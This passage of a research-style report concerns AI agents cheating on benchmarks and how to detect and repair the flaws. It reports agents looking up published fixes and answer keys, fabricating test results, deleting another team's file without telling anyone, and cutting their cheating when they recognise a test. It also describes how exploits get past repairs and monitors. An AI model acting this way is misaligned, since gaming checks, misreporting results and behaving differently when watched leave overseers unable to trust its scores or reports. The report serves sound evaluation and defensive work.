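The clean rate of 26.1% probably understates how often the agents could pass without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues marked any attempt in which the agent searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in its own test environment, even if it found nothing useful. Some of the 78 passes they marked may therefore have been the agent's own work. Attempts with signs of cheating passed 47% of the time and the others 39%, but agents may have searched for answers mostly when they were stuck, so the comparison doesn't show how much searching helped.

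In this first round, nobody had told the agents not to search the web. "Cheating" here means defeating the purpose of the test, whether or not the agent disobeyed an instruction.

**Why published rates differ.** Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, gave a rate of 0.3%. The Meerkat study, which Stein, Brown and colleagues published in April 2026, found 16 cases among 464 successful attempts. Part of the difference comes from what the auditors counted and what they divided by:

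| Audit | What it counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solutions obtained by cheating | All attempts | 0.3% (lower bound) |
| Meerkat | Solutions obtained by cheating | Successful attempts | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with signs of cheating | All attempts | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with signs of cheating | Successful attempts | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | All attempts with signs of cheating | All attempts | 33.0% |

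The 37.1% rate is more than 100 times the 0.3% rate. Dividing both counts by all attempts lowers the first to 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's figure, so the choice of denominator explains only a small part of the gap.

The rest of the difference between CAISI's figures and those of Kouremetis and colleagues has several possible causes, which the published figures don't separate. CAISI searched logs it had collected for other purposes. It found three successful cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from nine other models, most of them older or weaker, whose attempts still counted in the denominator. It counted a case only if cheating had produced the solution and a person had confirmed this. Unsuccessful attempts to get round a task were much more common in its logs. The agents that Kouremetis and colleagues tested had dedicated search tools, which probably made published solutions easier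 to find.

An exploit rate averaged over several models can be much lower than the rate for one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI found that o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the bug in five of its 498 attempts, or 1%. The published rate is 0.2%, because CAISI averaged over five models and the other four had no such cases. CAISI's highest rate was 4.8%, on its own version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to use a specific software weakness to affect a server. Some models instead overloaded the server, and the checker accepted the result.

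### Re-running the same agent

Kouremetis and colleagues also reran every model under two sets of rules. The first was a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's own files. The second was a stricter list of forbidden actions, with a threat of automatic failure.

| | No rule | Short rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 506 | 483 | 506 |
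| Passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passed with no sign of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Any sign of cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

(The short-rule column leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its attempts within six messages, often without taking any action.)

The models solved many more challenges without cheating when given a strict rule against it. Compared with no rule, there were 67 fewer cheated passes and 42 more clean ones. Cheating had contributed 15.4 points to the original score of 41.5%. If only clean passes count, the score fell by just 7.1 points, to 34.4%, because additional clean passes offset the other 8.3 points.

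Re-scoring can greatly underrate a model, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. With no rule, it passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only eight cleanly. Under the short rule, it passed 20, all cleanly. Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's total by about four, much less than the rise from eight clean passes to 20. Under the strict rule, the total fell to 14, so the threat of failure may have discouraged the model from some legitimate work.

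The exploit was still available in these re-runs, and 11 cheated passes remained even under the strict rule. Attempts that used web searches to cheat fell from 161 to 25, but attempts that probed the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Adding a rule to the prompt therefore only partly shows what would happen if the answers were inaccessible.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an example from a set of private test suites, most of them for reviewing contracts. Agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys that earlier work had left in their environment. When they couldn't reach the keys, the pass rate was 68%. The suites had only 9 to 100 cases each, but rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case. Even in the smallest suite, the 32-point drop is about three cases, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

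These two scores don't determine how many of the original passes relied on the key. The agents may have used it only for the 32% of cases they couldn't solve without it, or for every case, including the 68% they could have solved honestly. Passes that relied on the key could therefore account for anywhere from 32 to 100 points of the original score, and only a record of which runs had read the key would narrow that range. In either case, the sealed score of 68% is a fair measure of what the agents could do.

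Cursor collected both kinds of evidence for Opus 4.8 Max, which allowed the earlier estimate that the model could solve on its own about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved. Jain explains that benchmarks built from real, already repaired bugs are especially vulnerable because the solution exists somewhere in the project's later history or on the public web. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reports that Cursor's auditor read 731 runs without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them the model had looked up the fix in the public version of the project, and in 9% it had found the fix in the version history stored with the task.

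Sealing the environment lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Opus 4.8 Max fell by 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, while the older Opus 4.6 barely changed. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further than either, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The original scores therefore understated the lead of Opus 4.8 Max over Composer 2.5, which grew from 12.4 points to 19.0.

Another re-run on SWE-bench Pro tasks produced a fall of similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower on a test with controls against reward hacking than on the ordinary test, and attributes the difference to the design of the test environment.

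Some leaked answers affect scores much less. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, found that agents with web search were looking up benchmark questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI's *Background* reports that blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%. But Kouremetis and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same work, say that agents found the correct answers for only about 3% of questions. Losing so few answers cannot lower the score on a whole benchmark by 15%, so the drop presumably applies only to the affected questions. The full benchmark score would then fall by roughly half a point.

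### Retraining and newer models

The clearest evidence on retraining comes from small experiments such as Metoyer's, in which agents almost never solved the task until training penalised the exploit. Nobody outside the large AI companies can repeat this with a commercial language model. Outsiders can only compare each new model with the last, and the two differ in much more than the reward used in training.

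Scale AI's study, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, is the largest such comparison in this report. Its researchers audited 3,810 passing runs from 29 model-benchmark pairs across five benchmarks. A program first marked possible signs of an exploit, and a judge model then read the run. A second judge challenged the first judge's verdict, and if they disagreed, another model decided.

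The study separates confirmed violations from other unearned passes. A confirmed violation is an unearned pass with direct evidence showing how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. A sloppy answer that a weak checker accepts is unearned but not a violation.

On SWE-bench Pro, the study tested two successive Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on the same 70 tasks:

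| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 52 (74%) | 36 (51%) |
| Passed with a confirmed violation | 39 | 4 |
| Passed without one | 13 (19%) | 32 (46%) |

The number of passes without a violation more than doubled with the newer model, although a reader who saw only the first row would conclude that it was much worse at programming. In the stranding example, the headline score also fell while the number of agents freed rose.

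The study compared Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on the 49 tasks that Fable 5 and an earlier model, Opus 4.7, had both passed. Fable 5 had a confirmed violation on 36 of the 49, or 73%. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 and had violations on four of those passes, or 11%. Fable 5 had violations on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not pass.

Some of the fall from 73% to 11% comes from a change in which tasks are counted. If a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that task drops out of the calculation. To measure this effect, the researchers looked only at the 36 tasks that both Fable models had passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 67%, so the change in tasks accounts for about 7 points of the fall.

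The newer model, Fable 5.1, passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had committed violations. It committed only four violations in total, so it must have passed at least 20 of the 36 (56%) without one.

The 56% figure does not show how often Fable 5 would succeed without exploits. As with the OpenAI models discussed earlier, the comparison is between two different models, and the researchers did not equalize their test configurations. Fable 5.1 may have committed fewer violations partly because it had less access to the internet or to the projects' version histories, so the researchers do not attribute the decrease to better alignment. Measuring the effect of removing exploits would require rerunning Fable 5 without access to the answers.

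OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks the study gave them, and GPT-6 Astra passed 96. Perfect scores from two quite different models suggest that the researchers chose tasks those models had already passed. If so, a newer model could only match them or do worse, even if it cheated just as often.

Counting only confirmed violations can also understate how much a score is inflated. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations in its 104 passes, but the judges found another 29 passes unearned, bringing the unearned share to about 30%. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, Fable 5 had violations on two of 21 matched tasks and other unearned passes on eight. Whether an agent meant to cheat matters for judging the agent, but both kinds of pass inflate the score.

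Violation rates were high on SWE-bench Pro but lower on the other benchmarks. On MCP Atlas, which tests how well agents use external tools, no model had a violation rate above 4%. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-6 Astra passed 10 fewer of the matched tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the older model had committed violations on only four of those 10. The other six losses must have another cause, such as chance or a real difference in skill.

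All these counts depend on the automated judges. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 34 about whether the pass was earned, and on 31 when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. The automated judges gave the same verdict on all 31. This is reassuring only about clear cases, because the two researchers disagreed on the other eight runs. One of them was consistently stricter than the other.

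### Repairs that left the answer within reach

A score from a repaired benchmark is only as reliable as the repair. Scale AI's researchers repaired three tasks and had agents attempt them again. One was the robot description task, which agents passed in only one of nine attempts after the repair. Another was a programming task whose version history contained the official fix. Removing that history closed the exploit, and agents then passed the task legitimately.

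The third repair failed at first. It blocked the command that an earlier agent had used to read protected material, and the command no longer worked when the researchers replayed the old run. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one agent read it in a new set of seven attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, another set of attempts produced one legitimate pass, and no agent reached the protected material.

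In the study's terms, the first result is route closure, meaning that one recorded way to the answer no longer works. A stricter standard, empirical channel closure, requires that no agent reaches the answer by any route in a fresh set of attempts. Whether a repair meets this standard still depends on which agents the researchers try and how often. If agents read the leaked answer in one of every seven attempts, there is roughly a 54% chance that four attempts would all miss the leak, so a short test can easily pass a faulty repair.

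The coding-AI company Poolside had the same problem while training Laguna M.1, a coding model with 225.8 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion at a time (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the model's SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over one weekend during a training run. It reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped in the same way.

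The agent had been finding the official fixes in the version history stored with each task. The team removed the later history, but a review of individual runs then showed that agents also looked for the original project on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and collections of published software packages. Some of these searches failed, but the team concluded that repairs to the benchmark could not stop them all while agents had internet access.

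Adams and colleagues do not report a score for the same checkpoint after each repair, so their account shows that the 64% score was inflated but not by how much. The technical report describes the released models much more modestly, as competitive with the best open models of similar size.

Adams and colleagues also describe a case that would be hard to re-score, and they say nobody can dismiss it outright as cheating. An agent working on a graphics task found a published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration without copying it, as programmers do all the time. Auditors who disagree about whether such passes are earned will publish different corrected scores for the same runs.

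If exploits are only partly fixed, the corrected score is generally still too high. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety warns that its fixes for the benchmark may not cover everything and that the official copies of the tasks may still have the original flaws. Exploits can therefore inflate two published SWE-bench Pro scores by different amounts.

### When a fix costs nothing

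Removing exploits does not always lower the score. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each had an honest solution and some possible shortcuts. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with a hardened one:

| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | 83.2% |
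| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

Exploits fell by 88%, but success fell by only 0.4 points, which is well within chance.

Thaman measured success separately from the checks the agents could see. A program outside the agent's environment computed the correct results on hidden data and compared them with the agent's submission. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a small prediction model. Instead, it made up plausible test results and submitted an empty file as the model. The visible checker accepted this, but an empty file could not pass the test on hidden data. Removing exploits like this does not lower the success rate, because they were never counted as successes.

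Other exploits gave the agent correct answers that it could have found without cheating. OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Thaman counted the run as both a success and an exploit. When the hardened environment hid the file, o3 did the work and still succeeded, so the exploit had saved steps without raising the score.

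In the pass-and-fail arithmetic, u is close to zero in the first case and q is close to 1 in the second. Either condition is enough to keep the score nearly unchanged when exploits are removed. The exploits were also fairly rare. Hardening removed them from 5.7% of runs, so success would have fallen by only 5.7 points even if all of those runs had succeeded and the model could not repeat any of them without the exploit. In Cursor's audit, by contrast, the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, so the score could have fallen much further.

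The success rate stayed level after the fix, but a real loss of 1 or 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Thaman's margin of error for the fall in exploits implies about 3,000 scored steps in each environment. With that many, the difference between the two success rates is uncertain by about 2 points either way, and probably somewhat more because steps in the same job are related.

Removing exploits is also more likely to lower scores on harder tasks. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that left the possible shortcuts unchanged but lengthened the typical legitimate solution from 12 steps to 23. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase could be chance because its rate is so low, but the overall pattern is clear. Agents seem to take shortcuts more often when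 the legitimate solution is long, and they are also most likely to fail those tasks once the shortcut is removed.

### How often current models use exploits

Some of the newest models use exploits much less often than their rivals, at least in tests. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 safety benchmarks. The reward-hacking benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The seven models with the lowest reward-hacking rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results.

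| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates describe how agents behave in Gray Swan's scenarios, so they cannot be subtracted from a score on another benchmark. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than false passes. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The agent did free up the space, so the fault was the harm to the other team.

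A test a few months earlier by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was less encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The finding does not conflict with Gray Swan's low figures, because models that each cheated at least once could have very different rates of cheating.

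More seriously, models may behave differently when a test is less obvious. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

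These results come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a model's exploit rate can be low partly because the model recognizes that it is being tested. On peralice's wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan found the same rate for both models. Fable 5.2 also exploited known flaws in the grader of a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that nobody had designed as a trap.

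## Finding exploits and repairing the reward

People found many of the exploits described so far because they watched the agent or doubted a score that looked too good. Designers can also search for flaws deliberately, ideally before they publish a benchmark. Every common check misses some kinds of flaw, so passing one is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

### Policies that do no work

The easiest check is to run policies that make no attempt at the task, such as one that does nothing or gives the same answer every time. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Avalon-M1* that all such policies score about zero. While training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments, they made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories. In 16 of those, a trivial answer had earned much of the score.

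In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver. In 93% of the visible test cases for one of the driver's functions, the correct result was an error, so a driver that always reported an error was usually right. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from this trick. The best legitimate driver scored 0.37. In another environment, agents had to write an interpreter, and printing "error" for every program gave 75% of the best legitimate score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score. A large cluster of scores at one exact value is therefore a useful warning of a possible exploit, even if nobody has thought to test the trivial policy that produces it.

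A scoring rule can be safe against constant answers but not against guessing. One environment asked agents to separate valid cryptographic inputs from invalid ones, and multiplied the share they got right in each group. Calling everything invalid scores 0 × 1 = 0, but flipping a coin scores about ½ × ½ = ¼ of the credit. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a guesser would have earned about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but genuine solution. One remedy is a formula called Youden's J:

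J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

Constant answers and coin flips both average zero under this rule, and a perfect program scores 1.

Testing trivial policies cannot reveal exploits that take skill. In one compiler-writing task, an agent stored the correct outputs for the public test programs and looked them up instead of compiling. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission. This check would also miss the stranding bonus, because two agents that do nothing earn nothing. The designers would have to test a policy that does half the task, in which one agent heads for the exit and ignores the other.

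### A measure kept out of training

An outcome measure that plays no part in training can expose a flaw nobody has thought of. It can be as simple as a physical limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. For each task they estimate the shortest time the hardware could need:

minimum time = max(calculations ÷ calculations per second, data ÷ data moved per second)

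A result faster than this estimate triggers an audit, because either the estimate is wrong or the program has not done the work. False alarms are possible because the estimate depends on the size of the data but not on its values, so a legitimate program could beat it by taking advantage of repeated values.

The limit cannot catch a program that fakes a modest speedup. Lin and colleagues therefore also monitor the programs as they run and have a language model read the code. These checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault, with 259 cases, was computing at lower precision than the task required, which saves time without necessarily breaking the limit.

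An outcome measure also becomes less independent when developers use it to choose among training runs, because the choice would favour runs that happened to exploit any flaw in the measure.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Designers can also set a task that nobody can complete honestly, so any pass must come from an exploit. For instance, the instructions could ask for a list in ascending order while the test requires descending order. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark of this kind, ImpossibleBench, as a clean way to measure how readily agents exploit tests.

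The same idea would reveal the stranding bonus. If the exit locked behind the first agent to leave, no policy should earn more than 10 points, so an average of 17.1 would show that some points came from the bonus.

Impossible tasks reveal only the exploits that agents try. They are also an unreliable measure of how much exploits inflate ordinary scores, since agents may cheat more when honest work cannot succeed. Thaman's agents, for example, took more shortcuts when the legitimate solution was longer.

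### Automated searches

BenchJack is a language-model agent that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It can read the benchmark's source code while it searches, but its finished exploit may use only what an ordinary agent could see and do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten popular benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. It found 219 flaws of eight kinds, such as poor separation between agent and checker and answers stored where the agent could read them. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any task.

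Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect a single task. These results show only what an agent could have earned if it had looked for exploits as thoroughly as BenchJack did.

Wang and colleagues then had another agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, up to three rounds of patching brought that share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. The others had flaws in their basic design, such as running the agent and the checker in the same process. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches cannot make up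 for such flaws and that designers have to remove them.

Zhong and colleagues searched 1,968 tasks from five collections using agents that could not see the checkers' code, and found 323 (16%) exploitable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found 13 of 89 tasks exploitable, while BenchJack had exploited nearly all of what appear to be the same 89 tasks. The share of tasks found exploitable thus depends heavily on what the searcher could see, so a low figure from a search without the source code is not very reassuring.

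The hacker-fixer loop repairs flawed checkers using three agents. A hacker tries to pass the checker without solving the task, and a fixer changes the checker to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The hacker can read the checker's code, which makes up for some of its weakness as a model.

Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired checkers against a stronger model. On KernelBench, another benchmark of programs for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%, although the success rate of attacks the model devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. The loop can block only the exploits its hacker finds, and the hacker missed some that people had thought of. For other tasks, no change to the checker can fix the problem. One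 asked agents to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in the test environment this leaves the same traces as an ordinary deletion.

### Watching the run itself

These searches examine a benchmark before the agent starts, and most checkers examine only the agent's final submission. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied when exploits happen during a run. They selected 456 of more than 31,000 public agent runs for people to label, and 314 of those 456 contained an exploit. The collection includes exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited, so this is not a normal rate. Agents typically did a good deal of legitimate work before attempting an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%.

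In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a method from the records it had received, while another found the published answers online and copied them into the required format. Both passed with the same reward. A check before the task started could show that agents had access to the answers, but not which agent would use them. Inspecting the submitted files afterward would not reveal the copying, because both files were acceptable and nothing in the second showed where it came from.

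Checking a task before the run is still worthwhile, because most of the conditions that make an exploit possible already exist by then. When Zheng and colleagues pooled five automatic scans of each task's files, they recovered between 77% and 100% of the complete exploit routes, depending on the benchmark. But these scans can't find routes that lie outside the task's files. One agent, for example, wrote to a protected folder through the software that managed its test environment.

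Someone therefore has to examine the runs, and it is best to begin with the highest-scoring ones because they are more likely to contain exploits. Zarov and colleagues took the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, reconstructed the submitted work from the record of edits, and checked what it did. Each round of their audit covered at least 10,000 sessions, so they used programs to search the rest for suspicious patterns.

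A transcript of an agent's actions is often not enough to tell whether the agent exploited the reward. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the transcript and the result, and asked it to decide. Its answers were right about 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the exploiting runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. A transcript shows what an agent tried, but often not whether the attempt affected the grade. In a theorem-proving task, one agent made two improper changes. The first never reached the checker, while the second switched off the test that the proof's validity depended on.

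The BenchShield system adds records from outside the transcript, such as which files reached the checker and where the final score came from. It was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. It gave no verdict in 18 of 144 cases, and counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%. The 36% and 84% figures come from tests on different sets of runs, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the extra records help.

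### Repairing StoreBench

*StoreBench*, the simulated online clothing shop mentioned earlier, is an unusually well-documented case of repair. An agent runs the shop for between 30 and 365 simulated days, divided into windows in which it can take a limited number of actions. Its score runs from 0 to 1:

R = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

The business score is the growth in the shop's net assets, rescaled so that a policy that never acts gets 0 and the best scripted policy gets 1, then clipped to that range. Reliability is the average of the share of orders shipped on time and the share of returns handled. Continuity is the share of windows the agent attended.

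The designers examined 756 runs of an early version and searched its code for loopholes. They found seven exploits, including these three:

| Exploit | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that quit after 5 of 60 windows got full continuity credit | The formula divided by the windows played | The formula divides by all the windows in the task |
| Ending the run cancelled open orders without a fine | The final accounts dropped unfinished orders | The final accounts enforce every obligation that fell due during the task |
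| A refund of 80 cents on the dollar got full credit | Any refund above a minimum share counted as complete | Credit rises with the share refunded |

The first repair cuts the continuity reward for an agent that walks off from 0.1 to about 0.008. Before the repair, 97% of the runs had full continuity, including 16 in which the agent had walked off, so the term hardly distinguished those agents from the ones that stayed.

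Free cancellation was the most widespread of the three exploits. In 478 runs, the shop escaped at least five obligations this way. Any run that ended with open orders got the benefit automatically, so the agents did not necessarily plan it.

The refund repair shows why the size of a penalty matters. A shop that refunds only 80% on every return now loses a fifth of its credit for returns, which is 0.02 of the total score, but it keeps a fifth of the refund money. If that money raises the business measure by more than about 0.03, underpaying customers still scores higher than refunding them in full.

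For each exploit, the designers wrote a regression test, a small program that retries the exploit and raises an alarm if it works. The tests run after every change to the code. The designers also wrote a scripted "exploiter" that plays every known exploit, and they run it whenever they recalibrate the scores. The exploiter now averages 0.04. The scripted policies that trade without exploits average between 0.46, for one that ships everything without making any decisions, and 0.76, for one that uses sensible rules of thumb. A policy that attends every window but never acts gets 0.10, all from continuity, which is a small exception to the rule that trivial policies should earn nothing.

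The exploiter's low score is evidence only about known exploits. It plays them all together, so losses from one could hide a profit from another, which is a good reason to test each one separately. To look for unknown exploits, the designers ran two simple automatic searches for high scores on one task, with 300 episodes each. The best results were 0.21 and 0.40, well below the pass mark of 0.72. Training a policy is a harder test. When they trained a language model on five other tasks, its average score on the main benchmark rose from 0.14 to 0.37. The share of orders it shipped on time rose from 65% to 89%, so at least part of the gain came from doing the job better.

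The designers also found two bugs that had penalised honest play. In the first, the shop compared each instalment of a refund separately with the required minimum, so a return could stay unresolved even after the customer had received all the money. This happened to 4,965 returns in 496 runs. In the second, a rounding error could make the default full refund a fraction of a cent too high, and the payment system then rejected it, while smaller refunds went through.

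The rounding error and the refund exploit together pushed agents towards underpaying, because the correct refund failed and the partial one earned full credit. A partial refund in one of the old runs is therefore poor evidence that the agent was gaming the score.

### Choosing a repair

The simplest repair is to delete the exploited term, which works when the rest of the reward already favours the intended task. Zarov and colleagues found environments in which the reward grew with the number of tool calls, and they fixed this by rewarding only the final result. Deleting the stranding bonus would also work, because without it cooperating earns more than stranding. Deletion is less attractive when the term has a purpose. Removing the continuity term from StoreBench would have closed the loophole, but it would also have removed the direct reward for staying to the end.

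**Penalizing the harm.** One repair is to penalize the harm an exploit causes, as StoreBench does with its fines for missed obligations. If the penalty is too small, the exploit still raises the score. If it is too large, agents may avoid the task altogether, as the clumsy rescue policy would with a penalty of 50 points per stranding. The limit for that policy is about 43 points, which is its average score before the penalty (13) divided by how often it strands an agent (0.3).

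For beginners, a smaller penalty is enough to make leaving not worthwhile. The pair that is just learning to leave together averages 10 points and strands an agent 40% of the time, so leaving stops being worthwhile for them when the penalty for stranding an agent reaches 25 points. With a penalty of 30, the clumsy policy would still score more by leaving, but the beginners would learn to stay inside.

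Opening the exit only when both agents are standing at it would prevent either from stranding the other. But the benchmark would then no longer test whether an agent waits for its partner, and some partial successes would become complete failures.

When one exploit is blocked, language-model agents often switch to another, as Scale AI and Poolside found. Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the project histories in a set of programming tasks, but in 24 of the next 66 sessions they audited, the agents downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those 24 sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers advise designers to enforce the property that the task depends on, for example by keeping reference answers outside the agent's environment, instead of blocking each exploit as it is discovered.

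Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the checker in its own environment would protect 82 to 95% of the tasks exposed to each of four kinds of flaw, such as visible answers or checker files that the agent can edit. But none of the isolation methods they studied helped when a checker treated a crash as a pass or accepted work that did not meet the task's purpose.

**Potential-based shaping.** Designers may want to keep a bonus because it helps agents learn. They can then rewrite it in the potential-based form introduced earlier, which with discounting is

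F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the number the designer assigns to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward worth less for each step the agent waits. Suppose square A has Φ = 0, square B has Φ = 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back gives −10, but it comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The rewards for the round trip therefore add up to zero, however often the agent repeats it.

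The same cancellation happens on any route. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total that shaping adds to an episode of T steps:

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The terms for all the states in between cancel. The agent does not choose its starting state, and in an endless run with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return.

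*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes say it can't. If states A and B both have potential Φ = −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, every step between them earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. A policy that goes back and forth forever collects a discounted total of 10, but so does every other policy that starts in either state, so looping brings no advantage.

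When episodes end, the term for the final state doesn't vanish by itself. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the guarantee covers endless tasks and tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Designers can treat the end of an episode as such a state and give it Φ = 0.

The stranding bonus shows why Φ has to return to 0 when an episode ends. Let Φ be 8 while exactly one agent is out and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The pair gets 8 points when the first agent leaves and loses them when the second one follows. If the episode ends with an agent still inside, the final step to Φ = 0 takes the 8 points back. Without that step, the pair keeps the points under the stranding policy, so the original flaw returns in full.

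*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that isn't of this form can change which policy is best. The guarantee for rewards of this form covers only the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't correct flaws in the original reward, so adding a potential to the faulty stranding reward would leave stranding as the best policy.

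StoreBench's training signal similarly rewards the agent for each window's change in the shop's wealth. Without discounting, these rewards add up exactly to the final growth, so an agent that keeps buying and selling stock gains nothing unless the shop ends up richer.

For the stranding benchmark, deletion seems the best choice. Shaping is worth adding only if agents fail to find the exit after the deletion, and a penalty is worth adding only if leaving one agent behind is worse than leaving both behind.

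### Checking that honest work still passes

A repair can reject honest solutions as well as exploits. To check for this, designers need to rerun a varied set of honest solutions that passed before the repair and examine every one that now fails.

A single reference solution is too narrow a test of whether a repaired checker still accepts honest work. In the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues saved time by using a ready-made solution in place of the solver agent. The fixer blocked a standard way of loading custom code that honest agents commonly used but the reference solution did not. The final checker stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest submission. After the researchers had the fixer relax two rules, the checker accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and 92% of another's, and still stopped all the attacks.

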